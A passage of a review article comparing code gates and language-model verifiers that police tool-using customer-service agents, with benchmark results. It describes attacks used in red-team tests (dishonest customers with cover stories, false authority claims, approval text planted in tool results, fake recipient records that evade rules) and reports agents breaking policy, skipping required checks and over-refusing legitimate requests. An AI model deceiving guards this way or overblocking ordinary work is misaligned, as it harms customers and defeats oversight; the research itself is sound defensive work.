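The retail policy, for instance, requires the agent to identify the customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two lookup tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have proceeded. NOMOS automatically repairs or discards such rules, merges duplicates and drops rules that appeared in only a minority of the five extractions. Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. In a separate test with all these checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

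These checks catch rules that can't work, but they miss working rules that misstate the policy. For example, the airline bars flight changes on basic economy tickets but allows cabin changes, and the agent makes both with the same tool. NOMOS's rule blocked that tool for all basic economy tickets. In a sample of NOMOS's refusals, all 15 that came from this rule were attempts to change only the cabin, and at least four should have been allowed. Yu and colleagues' hand-written version of the rule contained the same mistake.

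To catch some of these errors, NOMOS replays the rules over old conversations from an agent without a guard. It flags any rule that would have blocked nearly all calls to a tool in successful runs. In telecom, one extracted rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. In the replay, this rule would have blocked 47 of 49 such requests.

Yu and colleagues then tested the finished gate with Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized open model, as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules.

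| Measure | Airline, no gate → gate | Retail, no gate → gate |
|---|---|---|
| Write calls that break a rule | 66.3% → 2.6% | 30.8% → 6.9% |
| Write calls that ran | 353 → 116 | 611 → 582 |
| pass^1 | 39.2% → 47.6% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| pass^4 | 21.2% → 34.4% | 24.6% → 22.8% |

On airline tasks the gain in pass^4 was statistically significant and the gain in pass^1 was not. Neither retail change was significant.

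Most of the blocks concerned confirmation, the kind of rule that seems least suited to code. The gate records that the customer has confirmed and clears that confirmation when a write call goes through, so each change needs its own "yes". Another possible reading of the policy allows one "yes" to cover several changes that the agent has announced together. Under that reading, the unguarded agent's violation rate on airline tasks falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. The hand-written rules omit the requirement to list the details first, because code can't check it.

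### Comparisons with language-model judges

Yu and colleagues also built a verifier in the style of PolicyGuard and ran it on the same airline tasks. The agent passed 47.2% of single trials with the verifier and 47.6% with the code gate. It passed 38.0% of tasks in all five trials with the verifier and 32.0% with the gate, a difference of three tasks that could easily be chance. The verifier made 347 extra model calls over 250 conversations. Conversations took 37.1 seconds on average with the verifier and 21.3 seconds with the gate. When they replaced the verifier's model with one they could run locally, the share of tasks passed in all five trials fell to 16.0%, significantly below the gate's.

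In another of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 159 write calls under the clauses that their hand-written rules cover, and it disagreed with the rules on 77 of them. The researchers checked the records and found that the model had the facts wrong in 30 cases, including four where it ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour limit. The rules had missed a violation in three cases. Another 43 disagreements were about interpretation, mainly what counts as a proper confirmation, and one remained unresolved. The code was much more reliable on dates and prices, but it can't be used to determine what the policy's authors meant by a confirmation.

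*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, adds a plan to the rules. A language model writes the plan as a small program, with a step for each tool call and a condition for each branch. A proof tool checks the plan against formal rules before the agent acts on it. During the conversation, a monitor checks every call against the same rules. For example, the agent can cancel a reservation only after calling a tool that checks whether the customer has flown any part of the trip.

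They compared Soteria with NeMo Guardrails, which they set up so that a language model judged every call, and with AgentSpec, which enforces rules in code but has no plan. Each agent attempted the 50 airline tasks once. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the share completed without breaking any of Soteria's rules:

| Acting agent | No check | Language-model judge | AgentSpec | Soteria |
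|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48% / 34% | 46% / 40% | 60% / 50% | 60% / 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% / 28% | 56% / 32% | 50% / 36% | 62% / 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% / 30% | 52% / 24% | 56% / 26% | 70% / 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% / 52% | 70% / 54% | 62% / 56% | 88% / 88% |

Soteria's perfect record on violations is partly circular, since He and colleagues score every system with the rules that Soteria enforces. Those rules cover only tool calls. None of the 24 airline rules requires the customer's confirmation, so an agent could skip it every time and still have no violations. The cancellation rule also allows any insured ticket to be cancelled, whatever the reason.

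The language-model judge was also at a disadvantage because, as He and colleagues describe it, it received the proposed call, its arguments and the whole policy, but not the conversation. The theorem on call-only guards implies that no judge could tell a confirmed booking from an unconfirmed one with that input. The result is therefore weak evidence about a verifier like PolicyGuard's, which also reads the conversation.

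The task completion rates are more convincing because the benchmark determines them. Soteria had the highest rate, or tied for it, with all four agents, probably largely because of the plan. On retail tasks, completion with Opus rose from 53.5% to 90.4%. Without the plan, Opus often collected all the information it needed but then transferred the customer to human staff without making the change, an error that a gate that only blocks calls can't correct.

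Soteria's lead over AgentSpec's plain rules is less certain for the smallest agent. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4 mini and a smaller planning budget, the agent completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation under Soteria, 48.0% under AgentSpec and 37.6% under the judge.

### Training an agent on a gate's verdicts

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, used NOMOS's verdicts to train the agent itself, whereas a gate's verdicts are normally used only to block calls. Qwen3-8B attempted banking, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo that contained instructions planted by attackers. Yu then paired runs of the same task. In each pair, the preferred run succeeded without a forbidden call, and the rejected run ended at the first call the gate would have refused. Training on these pairs made the model more likely to act as it had in the preferred runs.

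To find out whether the verdicts mattered, Yu also trained versions with other kinds of rejected runs. On new tasks, with the gate turned off, they gave these results:

| Rejected runs used in training | Share of them with a forbidden call | Test runs with a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | n/a | 37.2% |
| Failures without a forbidden call | 0% | 31.9% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% |
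| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% |
| Runs with a call the gate refused | 100% | 10.3% |

The model made fewer forbidden calls afterwards when the rejected examples contained more of them, so it evidently learned something from the verdicts that it did not learn from ordinary failures. Once turned back on, the gate intervened in 8.8% of runs, down from 39.2%.

Again the same gate supplied both the training signal and the test, so the model may also have learned the gate's mistakes. Overall success rose slightly, but success on travel tasks that required a change to records fell from 64.3% to zero. On those tasks, the model seems to have learned to avoid write calls altogether. A company would also have to retrain the model when its policy changed, whereas with a gate it would only have to update the rules.

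### Dividing the work between code and a model

Code has the clearest advantage over a language model when a rule depends on records. A program doesn't miscount hours, and a customer's false story doesn't change its result. Engineers can read its rules and test them on thousands of old conversations before deployment. By Kang and colleagues' count, code could in principle check just over half of the airline's requirements.

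The rest depend on the conversation, including the customer's confirmation. Errors in code can also be hard to notice. NOMOS extracted rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy, and a missing rule produces no error message. Rules that are too strict can prevent an agent from completing most ordinary requests. In AgentDojo's office-chat tasks, NOMOS stopped every attack on the Gemma agent, but the share of ordinary requests that the agent completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Its rules refused any channel, person or web address that the user had not named, but the agent often had to find these by reading.

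Hybrid verifiers use a language model for some rules and code for others, depending on which suits the rule. In Winston and colleagues' checker, a model extracts the facts from the conversation and formal logic determines the decision. JevAct combines its model's answers with compiled code in a similar way. This keeps decisions consistent, but they depend on the model reading the facts correctly. A safer version would take every fact it can from the database and use the model only for what the records don't contain, such as consent or the reason for a cancellation. The model's answer could then block a call that passes the checks against the records, but could never approve one that fails them.

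A company that controls its own software has a simpler option, which is to build the record-based rules into its tools, as the retail shop's designers did, and leave the verifier to read the conversation. Reddy and colleagues recommend this approach.

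## Audits of single verdicts and of the steps taken

Rules built into the tools can hide a verifier's mistakes. In one airline conversation, the agent proposed a flight change and claimed that a $200 gift card balance would cover the $192 fare difference. The verifier approved the call, but the tool rejected it because the balance was too low. No record changed, and the run earned full marks because the task called for a refusal.

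An agent can also reach the right result by luck. If a customer truthfully says they booked this morning, an agent that cancels without opening the reservation leaves the same final records as one that checked. On some refusal tasks, the agent declines without proposing a write call, so the verifier never runs and the score doesn't measure the verifier's judgment.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) re-examined successful τ-bench runs for broken policy rules, statements that the data didn't support, and poor communication with the customer. Between 27% and 78% of these runs had at least one serious fault. When only clean successes counted, pass^4 fell to between 2% and 24%.

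### Verdict counts for three agents

Kang and colleagues logged every write call that PolicyGuard and ToolGuard judged on the airline tasks, including the blocked ones, and sorted the calls by verdict and type of task:

| Acting agent | Check | Refusal tasks: blocked | Refusal tasks: allowed | Action tasks: blocked | Action tasks: allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 14 | 0 | 95 | 138 |
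| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 12 | 3 | 161 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 3 | 1 | 93 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 2 | 1 | 203 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 18 | 1 | 164 | 132 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 5 | 11 | 150 | 52 |

If every write call on a refusal task counts as a violation, PolicyGuard blocked 14 of 14 violations with GPT 5.4, 3 of 4 with Sonnet and 18 of 19 with Gemini. The 95% intervals for these proportions are wide, at 79 to 100%, 30 to 95% and 75 to 99% respectively. They are also based on the assumption that the calls are independent, although an agent may propose the same forbidden change several times. PolicyGuard blocked a clearly higher share than ToolGuard only with Gemini, where ToolGuard blocked 5 of 16.

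Few calls were blocked because the agents usually refused without help. GPT 5.4 proposed only 14 write calls in 96 refusal trials with PolicyGuard. It had failed 13 of the same 96 trials when run without a verifier, so these few blocks could account for its whole gain on refusals.

Most of PolicyGuard's blocks, 352 of 387, came on action tasks. They can't all be counted as false blocks, because the labels come from the type of task and nobody reviewed the individual calls. An agent can propose a permitted booking before the customer has confirmed it, and the verifier should then block the call. GPT 5.4 passed 46 action trials with the verifier and 45 without, which suggests that many blocks were of this kind or did no lasting harm. Gemini passed fewer action trials with its verifier, so more of its 164 blocks were probably harmful.

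Kang and colleagues also claim that PolicyGuard blocks roughly half as often as ToolGuard. That is accurate only for Sonnet:

| Acting agent | PolicyGuard's block rate | ToolGuard's block rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 44.1% | 73.9% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.1% | 78.5% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.8% | 71.1% | 0.81 |

With Gemini, PolicyGuard blocked more calls than ToolGuard, 182 against 155, but its block rate was lower because the agent proposed more calls. A block often leads to another proposal, so the rate depends on how often the agent tries again as well as on the verifier's judgment.

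### False blocks in a simulated shop

Hashemi Rad and colleagues used a better label for false blocks in their test of an adapted PolicyGuard. Each of their shop tasks lists the correct actions. They counted a false block when the verifier stopped a call that matched one of these actions and never approved it later.

Across six agents, the verifier blocked at least one call in 307 of 1,242 runs with legitimate requests (24.7%). In 101 of those 307 runs (8.1% of all runs), it never approved a correct call, and 100 of the 101 failed. The other 206 runs include justified blocks, such as blocks on calls made before the customer had confirmed, and any false blocks that the verifier later reversed.

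One customer was due a refund without returning the item. The shop's back office had approved it, and the approval was in the customer's profile. The agent checked the approval, read back the details, got a "yes" and proposed the refund. The verifier found the approval but blocked the refund call three times because it saw no separate proof of a claim review. Under the shop's policy, the approval itself was that proof. The agent eventually transferred the customer to human staff.

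The checklist seems to have contributed to such errors. With Claude Opus 4.8 as both agent and verifier, lasting false blocks affected 17 of 207 legitimate requests with the checklist and 9 without it. The 207 requests are made up of nine versions of each of 23 originals, so a single misreading can recur many times.

A hand-written code guard interrupted only 32 of the 1,242 legitimate runs and caused no lasting false blocks. ToolGuard may therefore have done poorly on the airline's action tasks more because of errors in its compiled rules than because of a weakness of code in general, although the two guards enforced different policies.

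False blocks add up when a verifier runs often. If each check has a probability p of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) uses this formula to explain why runs of about 15 calls are hard to audit. With a 2% false-alarm rate, about 26% of fully compliant runs of that length would contain at least one false alarm. Checking only write calls lowers the figure to about 4% for a run with two of them. Real errors aren't independent, though, as the three identical blocks on the refund show.

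Reviewing each run separately also leaves some doubt about the labels. *LEANGUARD* assessed unguarded runs by five small models in two ways. Replaying the runs against its formal rules revealed forbidden calls that had changed records in 28 runs, about 2% of the total, while a language-model judge flagged 9.7%. The judge covered requirements missing from the formal rules, but it could miss evidence, and the model used as the judge had produced some of the runs it graded.

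### Cases behind the counts

Kang and colleagues read the conversations behind both of the violations that PolicyGuard allowed. One was the gift-card payment, which Sonnet's verifier approved. In the other, Gemini's verifier accepted the agent's claim that flight HAT352 operated on the requested date, but the tool then could not find the flight. Both tasks earned full marks in all four trials.

In the gift-card case, $200 covers $192, so at least one of the agent's figures must have been wrong. The verifier could have found the error only by comparing the figures with the records. Its instruction to trust only tool-confirmed values warns specifically about the customer's claims but not the agent's. Adding the agent's claims to that warning would be an easy change to test.

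*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that judge whether an agent has completed its task. The agent's confident statements misled these judges, whatever the outcome. The judges assessed whole runs instead of proposed calls, but a verifier that shares the agent's context reads the same kind of statement.

The false blocks came from applying the rules too literally. On the airline task where Gemini's verifier required the single word "yes", the agent passed all four trials without the verifier and only one with it.

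In another task, Gemini's verifier blocked nine calls. It correctly stopped a payment that used two travel certificates, since the policy allows one per booking, but it also required unnecessary disclosures. The agent recovered and passed all four trials, compared with three without a verifier. The number of blocks is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier helped. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each kind of error is.

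### Errors in the airline checklist

Some false blocks come from errors in the checklist. After a language model had generated and reviewed the airline checklist, Kang and colleagues compared it with the policy by hand. Of the policy's 43 requirements, 34 appeared exactly in the checklist, 8 were partially covered and 1 was missing. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy, including 2 with no basis in it.

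| Error in the checklist | Possible effect on the verifier |
|---|---|
| Omits the ban on changing cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip | Misses a forbidden change |
| Requires the customer to supply the reservation number | Blocks a change after the agent has looked up the number |
| Requires a check that the customer owns the reservation | Blocks a call for lack of a check the policy doesn't mention |
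| Requires the agent to explain when a refund will arrive | Blocks a call until the agent has done so |
| Gives gold members in business class three free bags instead of four | Demands $50 for a free bag |

Most of these mistakes would cause extra blocks. The verifier may overrule the checklist, but doesn't always. For example, Gemini's verifier required a second insurance offer, which matches a checklist item that the audit found too strict.

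PolicyGuard's designers did the audit themselves. They resolved their disagreements through discussion before publishing one set of labels, and they did not report how often they had initially disagreed. Still, the audit found errors that the model reviewer had missed, and a company could repeat it quickly for a policy this short.

### Near-misses

A near-miss is a run that ends with the correct records even though the agent skipped a check the policy required. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) used ToolGuard's compiled code to build an automatic test for skipped lookups. For a cancellation, for instance, the test runs the guard code that reads the booking time. Whenever that code looks something up, the test searches the agent's earlier tool calls for the same lookup, or for another that would have supplied the same information. If it finds none, the agent cancelled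 without verifying the booking time.

The researchers tested two search programs on about 400 runs that one of them had labelled by hand. The program that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote matched every label. The one that GPT-5.1-Codex wrote found every near-miss, but more than half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. The researchers used Sonnet's program for their main results. Because they chose it for its score on these runs, it may be less accurate on others.

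They then tested six agents on the corrected airline tasks, with 200 runs each:

| Acting agent | Runs with a write call | Near-misses, share of all runs | Near-misses, share of runs with a write call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 8.5% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93 | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 6.1% | 8.4% |
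| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 7.0% | 14.4% |

The headline near-miss rate of 8 to 17% is a share of all runs with at least one write call, including runs that failed, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of successful runs. Every near-miss is a successful run, so the rate among successful runs with a write call is probably higher.

Agents skipped lookups most often when changing flights. Many moved a customer to a new flight without checking that its status was "available". Some reused the payment method from the original booking without checking that it was still in the customer's profile. The test covers only lookups, so it would not flag an agent that never asked for confirmation. This partly explains why the rates are so much lower than those in *Beyond Task Completion*.

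Kang and colleagues adapted the measure to single calls. They took the write calls that ran on action tasks and counted the share that lacked a required lookup:

| Acting agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 33.8% | 38.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 35.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 22.2% | 15.9% |

The highlighted 8.5-fold reduction for Sonnet compares PolicyGuard with ToolGuard. Compared with no check, the reduction is 3.5-fold, and the improvements for the other two agents are much smaller. With GPT 5.4, almost three in ten of the calls that ran under PolicyGuard still lacked the required lookup.

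ToolGuard's high rates are less serious than they look, because its code fetches records itself and may have checked the facts even when the agent hadn't. But if PolicyGuard's verifier approves a call when the agent hasn't looked up a fact, nothing has checked that fact before the tool runs.

The improvement for GPT 5.4 also disappears under a slightly different count. *PolicyGuide* includes only calls from successful runs, which is closer to the original idea of a near-miss:

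| Domain | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 25.4% | 32.5% | 15.6% |
| Retail | 47.6% | 47.3% | 34.7% |

PolicyGuard now does worse than no check on airline tasks. GPT 5.4 had only 45 successful action runs without a verifier and 46 with PolicyGuard, so a few calls could account for the difference. Together, the two counts are not good evidence that PolicyGuard reduces skipped lookups with GPT 5.4. Sonnet's improvement is larger, but neither paper reports it for successful runs alone.

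### Procedure in telecom

The near-miss test does not work in telecom, where it gives a rate of zero with PolicyGuard, with PolicyGuide and with no check. It covers only the agent's own lookups before its write calls, while most telecom procedure consists of questions and repairs on the customer's phone.

Two of PolicyGuide's designers independently drafted procedural checks for the telecom tasks from the policy and support manual, then compared their lists and agreed on a final version. It covers identifying the customer, diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it, getting consent, making repairs in the right order and confirming that the repair worked. A run counts as valid only if it reaches the correct outcome and passes every check that applies. This is a stricter test than the safe-success audit, which looks for violations in tool use.

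*PolicyGuide* reports the results for GPT 5.4 on the 40 telecom test tasks, with four runs each. They include the two reduced versions of PolicyGuide described earlier:

| System | Correct outcome, of 160 | Correct outcome and valid procedure, of 160 | Valid share of correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 79 | 28 (17.5%) | 35.4% |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 (13.1%) | 23.9% |
| Graph in agent's prompt | 78 | 63 (39.4%) | 80.8% |
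| Verifier with raw policy | 104 | 68 (42.5%) | 65.4% |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 (56.2%) | 63.4% |

PolicyGuard produced nine more correct outcomes than the unguarded agent but seven fewer valid runs. The drop in valid runs could easily be due to chance, but 67 of PolicyGuard's 88 correct runs broke the procedure somewhere. Its verifier may still have judged every write call correctly because, under the timing theorem, the agent can break the procedure between those calls.

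Even without a graph, the raw-policy verifier had 68 valid runs to PolicyGuard's 21. Its lead in final outcomes was smaller, at 104 to 88. Checking at every customer message therefore seems to matter much more for following procedure than the outcome scores suggest. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, since this verifier also gave the agent guidance before each reply.

Putting the graph in the agent's prompt also had an effect that final records alone would not show. It more than doubled the number of valid runs but left the number of correct outcomes almost unchanged, at 78 against 79.

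PolicyGuide's lead should be treated with some caution because its designers also wrote the procedural checks. They based the checks on the same documents that GPT 5.4 had used to write the graph, so the system was following steps much like the ones it was scored on. They did not have outside reviewers repeat the audit. PolicyGuide also reached the correct outcome through an invalid procedure in 52 runs, and its designers have not traced the causes.

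A single missed step makes a run invalid, however minor the step. Among correct runs, the unguarded agent passed 86.4% of the individual checks, but only 35.4% of the runs passed all of them. Trying two repairs in the wrong order may delay the customer by a few minutes, while discussing an account with an unidentified caller could expose private information. A company that relies on write-call checks would need to decide which earlier steps its agent must never skip and add a check before each one.

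## Tests with deceptive users and planted instructions

A verifier that shares the agent's context reads everything a dishonest customer writes, as well as tool results, which can include text an attacker has placed in a record. Kang and colleagues point out that their verifier has the same access to users' content as the agent, though they raise this as a privacy concern. A guard that sees only the tool call would avoid this exposure, but it couldn't tell whether a booking had been confirmed. As a compromise, some deployed verifiers don't read tool results or the agent's messages.

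The agent's messages matter because a customer who convinces the agent of something false may get the agent to repeat it as fact. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) provides some evidence that such false claims could sway a verifier. In its deception tests, one model tried to get another model's approval. The second model approved in 40 to 44% of conversations with a false claim and in 27% of those without one. The gap was wide in one environment (48% against 16%) and small in another (48% against 44%). The deceiving models chose when to lie, so some of the difference may have other causes.

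### CRAFT's dishonest customers

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRAFT, the main test of policy-following agents against dishonest customers. CRAFT, built at IBM, is a team of language models that plays a customer who wants something the policy forbids. One model reads the policy and picks out the rules that block the request. Others plan a cover story, and the last one talks with the agent and adjusts to its replies.

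The researchers took their tasks from τ-bench. They found suitable airline tasks by running an agent without the policy, comparing its actions with the answer key and reviewing the differences by hand. In 20 of the 50 tasks, the customer's request led to a breach of the policy. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the forbidden action. If the agent gets confused and does nothing, both the agent and the attacker have failed.

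These are the results on the airline tasks with GPT-4o, now an old model, as both attacker and agent. Each task ran four times:

| Simulated customer | Success per trial | Tasks with at least one success in four trials |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| Emotional pressure | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| Attempts to override the agent's instructions | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Plain insistence | 47.5% | 65.0% |
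| Ordinary τ-bench customer | 42.5% | 60.0% |
| A well-known general-purpose jailbreak | 35.0% | 50.0% |

The last column is the pass@k measure, which suits attacks because a dishonest customer needs to succeed only once.

GPT-4o broke the policy in 42.5% of trials even when the customer used no deliberate deception, so CRAFT's tactics can account for only part of its 70% success rate. The other attacks produced violations at nearly the same rate as the ordinary customer. With 80 trials per row, emotional pressure and no pressure differed by only six trials. CRAFT's success rate fell to 55.0% without the model that analyses the policy, which suggests that knowing the rules, which many companies publish, helps an attacker.

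When GPT-4o attacked four other models of that period, the attacks succeeded in 53.8% to 80.0% of trials. The retail version has 30 tasks and tests one added rule, that the agent must authenticate the customer before any sensitive action. This rule is simple enough for a code gate to enforce. CRAFT got past it in 2.5% of trials against GPT-4o and 31.7% against Qwen2.5.

Nakash and colleagues also tried three defences that change only the agent's prompt. Telling the agent that the policy outranks the customer's wishes helped little. Repeating the policy before each reply worked better, especially when the reminder contained only the relevant rules. Even with that reminder, CRAFT succeeded at least once in four trials on more than 80% of the tasks, averaged over five agents.

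### CRAFT against verifiers

*PolicyGuide* reports results on the same 20 airline tasks with GPT 5.4 as both the agent and the verifier. CRAFT succeeded in 16 of 80 trials (0.200) with no verifier, 10 of 80 (0.125) with PolicyGuard and 7 of 80 (0.087) with PolicyGuide.

The unguarded agent resisted far better than the agents of 2025, though the attacking models may also have differed. The paper describes PolicyGuide as preventing 91.3% of the attacks, but the agent resisted 80% of them without a verifier. PolicyGuide reduced the number of successful attacks from 16 to 7, three fewer than with PolicyGuard. An exact test that treats all trials as independent gives a p-value of about 0.07 for PolicyGuide's reduction and about 0.3 for PolicyGuard's. Because each task ran four times, the trials are not independent, and these p-values overstate the evidence.

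The paper attributes the low rate to the verifier's rule of taking facts only from tool results. This is a sensible defence against CRAFT, which relies on false claims about eligibility. PolicyGuard has a similar rule, so the rule can't explain the difference between the two.

PolicyGuide is also weak here because it blocks a write call only once, so a deceived agent could get a forbidden call through by repeating it. The stress tests of this block started from saved CRAFT conversations, but the researchers forced the repeats, so the tests don't show how often an agent would repeat a blocked call on its own.

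### PolicyGuard's three probes

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard with three simpler attacks on the 24 airline refusal tasks, again with GPT 5.4 in both roles and four trials per task. In the first, the customer falsely claims that someone in authority has approved the request. In the second, the customer claims to have completed the required steps earlier. In the third, the results of two read-only tools contain planted text that claims advance approval. The table gives pass^4, with the number of tasks in brackets:

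| Attack | No verifier | Raw policy | Policy plus checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 (18) | 0.917 (22) | 1.000 (24) |
| False authority | 0.750 (18) | 0.875 (21) | 0.875 (21) |
| False claims of completed steps | 0.708 (17) | 0.958 (23) | 0.958 (23) |
| Planted text in tool results | 0.667 (16) | 0.958 (23) | 0.917 (22) |

The guarded agents refused more reliably than the unguarded one under every attack. According to the paper's abstract, PolicyGuard "preserves its refusal accuracy", but the recommended version lost three, one and two tasks under the three attacks, while the unguarded agent lost none, one and two. Each attack therefore lowered the recommended version's score by at least as much as the unguarded agent's, and the recommended version stayed ahead because it started with a higher score.

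The raw-policy verifier matched the recommended version on the first two attacks and beat it by one task on the third. It also did better under two of the attacks than with no attack. Attacks should not improve performance, so differences of one or two tasks are probably noise. The checklist's two-task advantage on ordinary refusals did not appear in these tests.

False authority had no measurable effect on the unguarded agent, so it was a weak attack on GPT 5.4. It is odd, then, that the recommended version lost the most tasks under it. But pass^4 counts a task as lost if any of its four trials fails, so the three lost tasks could be as few as three failures in 96 trials.

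### Why trusting tool results is not enough

Kang and colleagues say PolicyGuard resisted the two false claims because it was instructed to trust values from tool results over the customer's word. They did not test the verifier without that instruction, so the instruction's effect is unmeasured. Their explanation fits the first attack well, because no tool result shows the supposed approval.

Shared context probably also helps the verifier catch customers who falsely claim to have completed a step, because it can read the conversation and find no offer of insurance and no confirmation. If a company's customers move between chats, phone calls and human staff, the verifier would also need records of the earlier contacts to distinguish a false claim from a true one about steps completed elsewhere.

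Some facts, such as the reason for an insured cancellation, come only from the customer. If the customer lies about the reason convincingly, nothing in the records or the conversation will contradict the lie, so even an ideal verifier would allow the cancellation.

Planted text poses a different problem because it arrives inside a tool result, which the verifier is instructed to trust. A booking record can contain both fields filled in by the airline's software and free text written by a customer or business partner. PolicyGuard's rule separates customers from tools, but not these two kinds of content within one result.

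A write call ran in 11 of the 96 trials with no verifier and in 2 of 96 with PolicyGuard. Kang and colleagues reviewed the conversations to find out whether the planted text had misled the verifier. In one of the two PolicyGuard cases, the verifier explicitly rejected the planted approval but still allowed the call. In the other, its reasoning contained a mistake about eligibility and didn't mention the planted text. The researchers conclude that the text caused neither error directly. That conclusion depends on the verifier's written reasoning, which may not include everything that influenced the verdict. The researchers also describe the verifier's resistance as specific to the text they tested.

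Code that relies on the conversation's history has the same weakness. Kekatos and colleagues wrote rules that flag a payment or an email unless its recipient has already appeared in the user's account records or contacts. They then planted a false entry with the attacker's details in recorded runs. The most effective forms of this entry stopped the rules from flagging 94.0% of 403 previously flagged banking runs and 99.0% of 203 previously flagged office runs.

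The fix was to accept a recipient only if it came from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. None of the planted records then worked, and the rules still flagged the same number of real attacks and harmless runs as before. But the fix does not protect against an attacker who can alter the result of a genuine lookup. PolicyGuard's third probe was this kind of attack, since it planted text in results that the agent had requested.

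Handling that case requires separating the fields inside a result. Kang and colleagues recommend passing structured data to the verifier separately, marking free text as untrusted, and blocking the call when a field's authority is unclear. Yu's gate, whose verdicts also reduced attack success when used for training, already does part of this. It stores the user's words, the text of tool results, and the sender and recipient fields of account records separately, and it never counts anything from a tool result as the user's authority. An attack can still get through if the user has already asked for a change of the same kind or the attacker's account is already in the payment history.

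### Attackers who adapt

Kang and colleagues used one fixed attack of each type on all 24 tasks. This can show that a verifier resists those attacks, but it does not test the verifier against an attacker who studies it and changes approach. CRAFT adjusts its replies during a conversation, but Nakash and colleagues note that it does not learn from earlier attempts. A real customer can open a new chat and try a different story. CRAFT also plans around the policy, with no model of the verifier.

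Remediation could make deception easier, because the agent may tell the customer what a blocked call was missing. This does no harm if the missing item is a record the agent has to look up. But if only the customer can supply it, as with a reason for cancelling, a dishonest customer may learn what to claim next. No published test has measured this effect.

The test that comes closest is by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, whose simulated customers follow a plan for each scenario and choose their next tactic from the agent's replies. Unlike CRAFT, these customers never see the policy. The researchers tested six agents in a simulated shop, first without a guard and then with an adapted PolicyGuard or a hand-written code guard. These are the shares of attack tasks that the agents failed:

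| Acting agent | No guard | Code guard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48.4% | 36.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5% | 30.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% | 26.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.0% | 29.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 27.4% | 26.3% |
| Mean | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |

PolicyGuard removed about a quarter of the failures on average. The failure rate fell by 13 to 14 points for the three weakest agents but by only three for Opus. These rates are not comparable with CRAFT's, because this test also measures whether the agent completes a permitted alternative, which the customer requests after running out of tactics. An agent that resists the attack but doesn't complete that request still fails, so some of the remaining failures may not be successful attacks.

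The researchers also scored agents on resisting attacks while still serving honest customers. An agent earned credit for each explicit, safe refusal in proportion to its success on matching legitimate requests. The code guard raised this score by an average of 8.6 points and PolicyGuard by 2.0. With Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol, PolicyGuard lowered the score slightly, so its extra caution reduced success with honest customers about as much as it improved refusals of dishonest ones.

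When the customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation, the mean failure rate of agents without a guard was 56.3%, 17 percentage points higher than for the attacks alone. Resending the policy before the attack did not help the two agents on which the researchers tried it. A verifier with shared context would also read the earlier request, but the researchers did not test either guard on these longer conversations.

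An attacker can also avoid a verifier by pursuing a goal that doesn't trigger it. *LEANGUARD* reports that, across six domains, its code guard cut the success of direct attacks from 59.9% to 2.5% and of indirect ones from 15.4% to 4.5%. It also cut success on ordinary tasks from 60.2% to 24.3%. For attacks that need no tool call, such as getting the agent to misstate a bill or make a false claim about policy, the guard cut success only from 41.0% to 30.2%. Such attacks don't trigger PolicyGuard's verifier either, and it also ignores read-only calls, so a customer who persuades the agent to look up and read out someone else's details would never trigger it.

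## Deployed verifiers, and the cost of checking

Verifiers are already widely used in coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have one, and both companies have described how theirs works. Nearly all the performance figures come from the companies' reports on their own products.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users turned the checks off. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as a research preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a separate model called the classifier makes the decision instead.

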